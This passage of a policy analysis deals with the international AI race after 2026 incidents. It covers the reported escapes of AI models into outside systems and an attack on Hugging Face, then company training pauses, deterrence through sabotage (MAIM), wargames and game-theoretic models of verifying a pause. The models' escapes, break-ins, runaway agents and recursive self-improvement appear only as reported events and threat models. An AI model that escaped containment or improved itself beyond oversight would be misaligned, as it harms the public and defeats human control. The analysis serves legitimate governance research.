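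According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details, but warned that distrust could hinder it.

### Chinese advisers answer a real delay

In September, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua told Qi that no American company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to stop while it continued. Statements from two American companies on 30 November provided some evidence against this. Amodei disclosed in an essay that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company was using the time to protect its model weights, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real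 competitive cost".

After these disclosures, senior Chinese advisers at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December still rejected the two executives' calls to slow frontier research (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing the *South China Morning Post*). Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace, not a few company chiefs. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped technical progress.

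The advisers were not speaking for the government, and their position was less absolute than the headlines suggest. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own objectives. Advocates of a slowdown also worry about such systems, and a government that applied this exception strictly might have to restrain frontier development. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the panel, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the boundaries they have set.

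Anthropic's delay was also a weak test of Chinese intentions. It lasted weeks, came from one company, and partly served its own interests, since better protection for model weights makes them harder for competitors to steal. The Chinese advisers had two days to consider the delay and no way to verify it. In the November essay, Amodei also proposed laws that would bind American developers, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could deploy new capabilities and a safety body that could block unsafe jumps in capability. Congress had passed nothing of the kind. Beijing has therefore seen American companies make modest sacrifices and American politicians refuse larger ones, and its advisers understandably give more weight to the politicians.

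### Did China change its rules, spending or releases?

There is no clear sign that China loosened its rules, sped up spending or rushed out releases in response to the American pauses, as one would expect if it had exploited them.

China kept adding to its safety rules and standards during the second half of 2026 but put no binding limit on training. None of these measures matched the American companies' pauses or gave Chinese laboratories new freedom to take advantage of them.

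Moonshot also released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, while Anthropic was holding back its next training run. This looks like part of a normal product cycle, since Moonshot had released the previous version only months earlier. In December, DeepSeek and MiniMax both became more cautious about what they released, which would be unlikely if their country were trying to win over the leader's customers.

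Spending is harder to judge. Companies order chips and plan data centres long in advance, so a decision made in July might not appear in public figures for a year. Chinese companies were also short of advanced chips, which limited how much they could have accelerated. A pause of a few weeks gives a follower little reason to change its investment plans, but a halt that looked likely to last for years might give it one.

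China, then, largely continued as before. Its ministries rejected a slowdown, its companies kept building AI, and its diplomats agreed to exchange warnings. The United States did much the same, but it also restricted some of its own companies' releases and tightened controls on chips. Washington has tightened those controls repeatedly since 2022, so the November measures fit a policy that predates the incidents.

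### The Paris Call, the UN and a bill in Congress

Other governments mostly responded by promising to share information. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

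The Paris Call and the US–China channel both provide for alerts, but between different parties. OpenAI could warn France under the Paris Call, while the US government could warn China through the US–China channel. Unless someone links the two, a country such as Australia, whose Medicare service an OpenAI model entered, could be left out of both.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed ambassadors at a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. Two months later, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres cannot impose a framework, and the United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution.

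The most far-reaching proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

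If Congress had passed the bill, the United States would have been the first state to halt frontier development. The bill had not become law by early December, so foreign governments had no halt to match or exploit. The Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections, which may give a narrower bill a better chance, but Trump could still veto it. For now, Beijing can conclude from the bill that some American politicians want a halt, but not that the United States will adopt one.

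### How much did the incidents cause?

The July incidents clearly caused some of what followed. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training because their models had escaped into outside systems, and the state attorneys general opened their investigations because of the attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, the head of Hugging Face would probably not have addressed the Security Council.

The incidents are less clearly linked to the US–China dialogue. Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in May, and officials planned the September talks as a follow-up to that summit. They might have created a forum even if no model had left its test environment. The incidents probably influenced what the talks covered more than whether they took place. A channel for reporting incidents addresses the July events more directly than a general exchange about risks and benefits, and Bessent named runaway agents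 as a subject for agreement.

But other things also changed between May and September. Several Chinese open-weight models came close to the best American models, which gave the US government more reason to care about dangerous models it did not control. In late August, Bessent described guardrails to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups, a concern that comes as much from open weights as from escaping agents. Both leaders also wanted a successful summit, and a hotline is easy to announce because it requires no concessions from either country's laboratories.

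The break-ins of 2026 did not persuade the American or Chinese government to slow down. They are limited evidence of how either would respond to a severe accident, because they caused no known deaths and no lasting damage to essential services. They also came from American systems, so Chinese commentators could blame American companies, while Washington treated the problem as one that better safeguards could fix. Neither government has yet had to respond to an accident in which a model built in its own country frightened its own public.

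The timing also makes it hard to separate the effects of an incident from those of a pause. China learned about the break-ins and the companies' training pauses at about the same time, then received a slowdown proposal that came with demands for tighter chip controls. Its rejection can't show how it would have responded to a pause without those demands, still less how it would respond to a halt that the US government ordered and was willing to let Chinese inspectors verify.

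## Could a rival accelerate or strike first?

A halt of a year or more, unlike the American companies' brief pauses in 2026, would give a follower time to act before the leader came back stronger.

### Three kinds of pre-emption

The follower could speed up to finish before the leader restarts. If it expected to lose after the restart, as it does in Li Gan's simulation of a 36-month halt, it would be working to a deadline, and time for safety tests would seem harder to spare as that deadline approached. To outsiders, its new data centres and lighter rules would look much like an attempt to exploit the halt. But a credible promise from the leader to restart gradually might persuade a frightened state to slow down, though not a state that simply wanted the lead. Fear can also drive a race without any halt, as in the Preemption outcome of Roussel and colleagues.

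A state could also hurry to secure an advantage before an agreement fixes everyone's position. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the United States proposed scrapping battleships that were still under construction. Japan had commissioned the *Mutsu* weeks earlier, insisted that it was complete, and kept it. The nuclear powers also rushed their tests before the 1958 moratorium. In AI, a state might stockpile chips or finish a large training run during negotiations. Newer chips normally make a stockpile obsolete within a few years, but the stockpile would keep its value under an agreement that limited new purchases. The temptation to rush is therefore strongest when an agreement looks likely to be reached and to last.

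Finally, a state could disable its rival's project, by covert sabotage or open attack. Let p be the chance that the rival's project, left alone, ends in disaster for the state considering a strike. Let L be the size of that loss, r the share of the danger that a strike would remove, and K the expected cost of striking, including retaliation. A strike then pays if

r × p × L > K.

Suppose, for illustration, that L is 100, K is 15 and a strike would remove half the danger. Striking is then worthwhile once p exceeds 30%. Most of the debate about sabotage is about one of these four quantities.

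### The argument that sabotage would deter a race

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The argument has five premises:

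- A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless.
- Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use the system peacefully.
- The likeliest route to such an advantage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. This could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. It is also a likely way to lose control, so rivals would be in danger whether the project succeeded or failed.
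- Governments understand this, or soon will.
- They can disable a frontier project, because it depends on large, visible data centres and fragile supply chains that would take a long time to protect.

States will therefore act when a rival heads for superintelligence. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start a superintelligence project, and if both governments reason this way, neither starts one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence would then slow both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other.

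Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, predict that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone approves. Separately, they recommend ways to make this less dangerous. States should agree on an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses from mild to severe, so that each step warns of the next. They should also discuss which activities would provoke a response, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they alarm rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

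The argument depends heavily on superintelligence giving a state a decisive advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that it would, because the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. But those wars were over who would govern a country, and a state might fear a much stronger rival even if the rival could never occupy it. Believing that a rival would gain a decisive advantage is also enough for a government to consider a strike, even if the belief is false.

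### Objections and replies

To deter a rival's AI project, a state must be able to see what the project is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that the deterrence proposal understates this problem. Satellites can find a data centre, but they cannot show whether the models inside have begun to improve themselves. A government might therefore strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that inspections would help. They make a good case for inspections but concede that deterrence may fail without them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise concludes that a regime of threatened sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

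Critics also say that the proposal lacks red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is one such line, and that it doesn't need to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. But a recursion may be harder to spot than a blackout, because AI can take over research one task at a time. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion. Deterrence would have to reverse those plans, which is harder than discouraging something nobody has begun.

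David Abecassis, another critic, worries that a recursion could be over within days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold if those projections proved wrong. An earlier threshold would give more warning but also forbid more ordinary research.

The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having a rival wreck it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to a state that expects a 90% chance of sabotage. If the state would lose only the programme, trying is worth 1 on average and giving up is worth 0, so it tries. Deterrence works only if the attempt has some further downside. Hendrycks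 and Khoja say it does, because a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing inspections. If that downside came to 2, trying would be worth −1.

A strike is also less attractive if engineers can repair the damage. If it removed only a fifth of the danger instead of half, p in the earlier example would have to exceed 75% for the strike to be worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without ending a project, since it delays the work and shows that worse may follow. The attacker might then have to repeat the sabotage, risking retaliation each time.

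Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that MAIM is less reliable than nuclear deterrence, partly because a victim might not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this objection doesn't apply because MAIM depends on stopping a project in advance, not on retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because China and the United States could each hit back, whereas Iran could not do the same to the United States.

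The most serious objection to threatening sabotage is that it could lead to escalation. Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and they call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think a bid for total dominance is also unilateral and coercive, so they see sabotage as a form of self-defence. They also expect some preventive violence if there is no agreed framework. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

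Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better security could also add to instability. If it made covert sabotage impossible, missile attack would be the only credible threat left, and each state would have to choose between accepting its rival's project and starting a war.

Root reaches a bleaker conclusion with a formal model of the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage alone will be enough, but in the one-round version of Root's model both states choose sabotage, even though mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, or the option of a pre-emptive strike, makes the contest less stable.

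Other researchers would rather reduce the fear that makes a strike attractive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr notes that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared subjugation, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever builds AGI first. In the inequality, resilience lowers L, so a state needs a much higher p before it strikes. Resilience may be the most robust of these policies because it requires neither trust nor good intelligence about the other side. It offers less protection against loss of control, which could begin in either country.

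### What a halt does to the reason to strike

If the leader visibly stops, p falls at once. The follower can also wait, because it could still act later if the leader resumed. A strike on idle laboratories would risk a war to prevent development that had already halted, so the follower probably has the least reason to attack in the first months of a halt.

Halting may give the leader more reason to attack. If the follower keeps going and is about to overtake it, the leader becomes the state that fears domination. It could restart development, accept second place, or try to disable the follower's project. It could also announce in advance that it would not allow the follower past a certain level of capability, which would make the halt harder to exploit. *Superintelligence Strategy* expresses doubt that rivals would match a voluntary moratorium, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states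 need a way to detect violations and stop them. The leader's threat might enforce a halt even if the states don't trust each other, but a government that stopped for safety would then be risking war to stop its rival.

If the leader's compute keeps growing during a halt, the follower's fear could return. The follower might have put p at 35% before the halt and at 5% just after it began. If the leader is about to restart with twice as many chips, p might rise to 50%, above the 30% at which a strike becomes worthwhile in the earlier example. The last weeks before the restart would then be the most dangerous, especially if the leader had announced a fixed date but not how fast it would go.

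Better security could bring that moment forward. If the leading country used a halt to secure every laboratory, as Anthropic did with its own systems in late 2026, it might alarm a rival that relied on covert sabotage, because the rival would have to act before the work was finished or lose the option. The leading country could reduce this danger by accepting inspections as it improved security. The rival would then lose its means of sabotage but gain some assurance that it didn't need them.

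A long halt also leaves more time for mistakes. In RAND's collection of papers *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps argues that a long, ambiguous period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation. During a halt, officials would spend months interpreting new data centres, recruitment and small experiments, any of which could be routine or preparation for rapid development.

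After an AI incident, a rival may fear the system itself as well as the leader's advantage, which gives it another reason to strike. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists both fears as motives for sabotage. Suppose a follower puts the chance of domination at 20% and, after an incident, the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 15%. If it treats these as separate and equally bad outcomes, p rises to 35% and a strike becomes worthwhile, although neither fear would have been enough alone. Both chances fall if the leader halts in response, but if the leader carries on and refuses to explain what happened, the follower has to assume the worst. Even then, a strike could backfire by disrupting the engineers trying to regain control.

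### Wargames of an AI race

Researchers have tried to study such choices through role-play. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, teams act as governments, such as the United States and China, and as companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. They choose policies and research projects, and facilitators decide what follows. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years reported that AI races tended to destabilise relations between the teams. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these were not always robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

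TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The session illustrates how an attempt to slow a rival could lead to war, but it isn't evidence of how likely that is, because the moderator set the odds.

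RAND has run exercises in which participants act as the US president's senior advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached it already and had asked for government support. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and were more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

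The scenario assumed that China had decided to race, so the exercise shows how Americans might react to that decision, but not whether China would make it. In 2025, Mateusz found no clear statement from the Communist Party that it sought world domination through AI, and warned that an American crash programme could provoke the race it was meant to win.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Robot Insurgency scenario describes players responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players first had to work out who was responsible, because the right response to an attack by China was incompatible with the right response to one by terrorists or by an AI that nobody controlled. For example, retaliating against China would ruin the chance of getting its help to contain a runaway AI.

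Two runs of an AI Futures Project exercise varied which government was alarmed, while the other teams tried to act as they expected real governments and companies to act. In one run, the American government was competent and very worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the human players won easily. In the other, China was competent and worried but also considered American dominance unacceptable, and the AI won easily. One player attributed the difference to China's weaker leverage, but with only one run of each, chance or the players' skill could explain it just as well.

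None of these games can show how likely a real government is to match a halt, accelerate or attack. The players face no voters, generals or party rivals, and nobody dies if they choose badly. People outside the Chinese leadership can only guess how it would reason. A game about racing also encourages people to race, and the designers' assumptions about how fast AI improves affect which choices succeed. The disagreements among players who had the same information are more useful. In Two Moonshots, players disagreed about how much the first country to build AGI would gain, and their answers affected whether they would risk a crisis with China.

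## What would make a rival more likely to match a halt?

A country that halts AI development can choose terms that reduce what its rival gains by continuing. It can make its halt conditional on the rival's from the start, or it can stop first for a fixed period and extend the halt only if the rival has joined by the end. The second option resembles Osgood's small, announced steps, except that everyone knows in advance when the step will end.

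### Stop first, stop together or wait for a treaty?

Suppose two states are in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts two years. Each month, each state gets 3 if both have stopped and 2 if neither has. If only one has stopped, it gets 1 and the other gets 4.

If the leader stops unconditionally, the follower carries on and gets 4 a month. If the leader stops for three months and will resume unless the follower joins, the follower does best to carry on until the deadline and then stop, because from then on it gets 3 a month if it stops and 2 if it doesn't. The leader gets 66 in total if the follower joins and 45 if it doesn't, compared with 48 if neither state ever stops. The three-month halt is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that the follower will join. A 12-month halt would not be worthwhile, because the leader would get only 48 even if the follower joined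 at the end.

Waiting for a treaty protects the leader from being exploited, but both states keep racing while they negotiate. Each state gets 60 if the talks take a year and succeed, and 48 if they fail.

These calculations assume that the follower makes no lasting gains during the trial halt. In Gan's catch-up model, the follower would close part of the gap, leaving the leader with a smaller lead for a second attempt. The follower also has to believe that the leader will resume, unlike Gorbachev, who kept extending his nuclear test moratorium.

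If both states say they will stop only when the other does, each may wait indefinitely. They can avoid this by agreeing on terms in advance. In Astral Codex Ten's dialogue, the supporter of a pause suggests that the United States and China set a red line that would start a pause and "green lines" for the safety controls that would end it. An incident could then trigger a halt that both governments had already accepted, which would be much faster than negotiating one afterward.

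A conditional halt may also be easier to defend at home. The poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity does not show whether this is true, because people can fear AI and still oppose stopping alone. A survey experiment could test this by telling randomly chosen groups that China had joined a pause, refused, or not yet answered, and comparing their support for a pause. The same experiment in China, with the countries reversed, would be as useful but harder to interpret, because people there may be reluctant to contradict official policy.

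### What AI companies promise if competitors hold back

In 2023 Anthropic committed to adequate safeguards regardless of what its competitors did, but it abandoned that approach in February 2026. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

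Anthropic now has three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two rows of the table concern "highly capable" models, which could replace its research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay development? |
|---|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead, with no competitor close to such a model | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer has a significant lead |
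| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay if it is in a close race with a careless competitor, although it says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. Many American officials believe their country is in that position with China. The promise to match careful competitors also requires strong evidence about all of them, so one secretive laboratory could be enough to suspend the promise. A developer that wants others to match its restraint therefore has to give them evidence of that restraint.

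OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the opposite case, in which a competitor is less careful. It allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. If two companies both followed this rule, neither could lower its safeguards below the other's, but if a rival ignored it, OpenAI could still lower its safeguards to just above the rival's.

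The same framework contains an unconditional rule. If a model reaches a "Critical" level of danger, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause came after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the framework.

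By late November OpenAI, too, had proposed common safety standards for developers, in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, but OpenAI did not specify the exact thresholds. It argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind.

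GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* praises Anthropic's honesty about promises it might not have kept, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. A government that promised to halt AI development regardless of what its rival did would face the same doubts about whether it would keep its promise. Anthropic's unconditional approach lasted less than two and a half years, and a government would face pressure from elections as well as from competitors.

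### Why a modest chance of detection can be enough

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* includes a game about whether two countries would keep an agreement to pause AI development. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and either can secretly resume. In the example, a country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, and the two share control equally unless one gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

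| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps the pause while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the choice between halting and racing is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme. It would do so because its payoff from racing is 1.0, compared with only 0.6 from continuing to wait. The cheating country's payoff would then fall from 3.2 to 1.0.

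A state that cheats therefore gains 0.7 over keeping the pause if it goes undetected, but loses 1.5 if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is above about 32% (0.7/2.2), a state does worse on average by cheating than by keeping the pause.

How much monitoring this requires depends on the response window, the time between the start of a secret programme and the moment when it is too late to respond. In the main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, so the window is 12 months. If m is the average monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme, they find it within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A 32% chance within 12 months requires m to be at least 0.032, which means an average wait of at most about 31 months.

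Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), so it will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring. At the assumed cost of 27 per unit of monitoring (m), each country would fund an m of up to 0.056. The agreement is possible because it requires an m of only 0.032.

This deters cheating with little effort, but it leaves considerable danger. A country that cheated anyway, perhaps because a faction in its government wanted to, would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the countries would have to raise m to about 0.19, more than three times the level either would choose.

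Monitoring also leaves in place the other equilibrium, in which both countries race. If each country expects the other to cheat, it gets a higher payoff by cheating too (1.0 rather than 0.6). Good inspections make an agreement possible, but each government still has to believe that the other intends to keep it.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

In Gan's game, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. The follower's window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

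As the window gets shorter, inspectors have to discover cheating at a higher rate to keep the same 32% chance of discovering it within the window. With the most monitoring that both countries would accept, the window has to be at least 6.9 months, and it falls below that in month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring required would reduce each country's payoff to 0.70. Neither country would agree to that, because each gets 1.0 from racing.

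| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower's own research is equivalent to 7% of the leader's compute, instead of 1.7% | 8.0 |
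| The follower's own research is equivalent to 18% | 2.5 |

Matched safety research helps because it lowers the risk of catastrophe only while both countries comply. This makes cooperation more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspections. Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect, because the agreement can then hold until month 31.8, when too little of the pause is left for a secret programme to catch up before the scheduled restart.

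The last two rows matter most for the United States and China. If China has about a tenth of American compute, as Scott Alexander estimated, their case falls between those rows, and an agreement would last less than eight months at the assumed cost of monitoring. A follower that depends less on the leader's work is harder to hold to a pause. If China continues to close the gap in chips, an agreement will become harder to sustain than it is now.

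More fear does not always make the agreement stronger. Gan also runs the game with the risks from the catch-up simulation, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a race, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race looks survivable enough to make the leader's threat to race credible, and cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk for the leader alone instead of 75%, cooperation would be worth less and last only until month 0.1.

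The dates are therefore very sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the other national values and the cost of monitoring are also illustrative. The game also treats the moment the follower overtakes the paused leader as decisive. In the same model, the leader can still finish first after it restarts, so the time limit applies only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself. The direction of each effect is more reliable than the dates and gives negotiators fairly clear priorities, with cheap inspections and a quick restart near the top.

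### Can Plan A last five years?

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal for such an agreement, Plan A, in July 2026. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. Research is open to both sides.

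Plan A depends on China's agreement from the start. *Introducing Plan A* describes a US government alarmed by a series of frightening AI capabilities but convinced China would continue its research if America slowed down alone. The plan includes a restart because the AI Futures Project doubts any treaty can last forever. hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* gives the example of the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after about thirty years. If an AI treaty is going to end anyway, it is better to resume under good conditions than in a sudden race.

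The planned pause lasts 60 months, well past every date in the table. Under Gan's formulas, matched safety research and monitoring at half the cost would together extend the agreement only to about month 42. On these numbers, Plan A would fail well before 2040.

But in the game, a cheating country can use its whole research programme in secret, which Plan A's audits are meant to prevent. If a country could hide only a tenth of its research compute, its secret research would run at about a third of normal speed, because speed in the model depends on the square root of compute. Growth in compute would take about 20 months to make up the difference, so the limit on how long the agreement could last would move from month 18.9 to about month 39. If the country could hide only 2% of its research compute, the agreement could last the full five years.

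Open research makes the test harder to pass. After six years of sharing results, the two countries would probably be nearly equal, so a country that ran a secret programme would take the lead at once. If a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress were decisive, Gan's limit between equals would be month 12.4, and inspectors would have to keep hidden compute to about 1% for the pause to last. Game theory cannot establish whether they could find 99% of a rival's chips, which would take evidence from smuggling records, factory output and electricity use.

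The countries could also stop adding chips during the pause. The window would then stay at its original length, because it shrinks as compute grows. But they would have to give up new data centres that could serve ordinary customers, and freezing construction would make the halt much more expensive for the companies involved.

### Does inspection give away too much?

Rivals may refuse inspections even when both want an agreement. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who read training records to confirm that a company has halted development could learn how to build its models, and those who visit data centres could learn which ones to attack. The Soviet Union resisted inspections in the test-ban talks for a similar reason.

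The game's monitoring cost covers money and effort but not this loss of security. The game assumes that each unit of monitoring costs 27, and the agreement cannot start if that cost exceeds 47. A government would therefore refuse from the first day if it valued the secrets it would expose at three quarters of the ordinary cost of inspection.

One reply is that inspectors can learn a lot by counting chips and measuring electricity use, without reading anything sensitive. For a training run, they might need to see only how much computing it used. The supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue thinks light monitoring of data centres would be less intrusive than nuclear inspections have been. That is plausible for large training runs, but finding small experiments may require closer inspection.

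Plan A proposes opening the research so that inspectors would have fewer secrets to steal. This suits the follower better than the leader, because the leader would be giving away the work that keeps it ahead. The leader might accept it if the agreement made that lead less important. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to companies in its policy, which says that developers under a credible common safety regime would no longer have to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

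The 32% result suggests a third option, which is for each government to keep its most sensitive military sites closed if it opens enough of the others. Inspectors who need only a moderate chance of finding a secret programme do not have to see everything. But the closed sites are where a government would hide such a programme. Both countries also have to agree to the same level of monitoring, so the one with more to hide would set that level.
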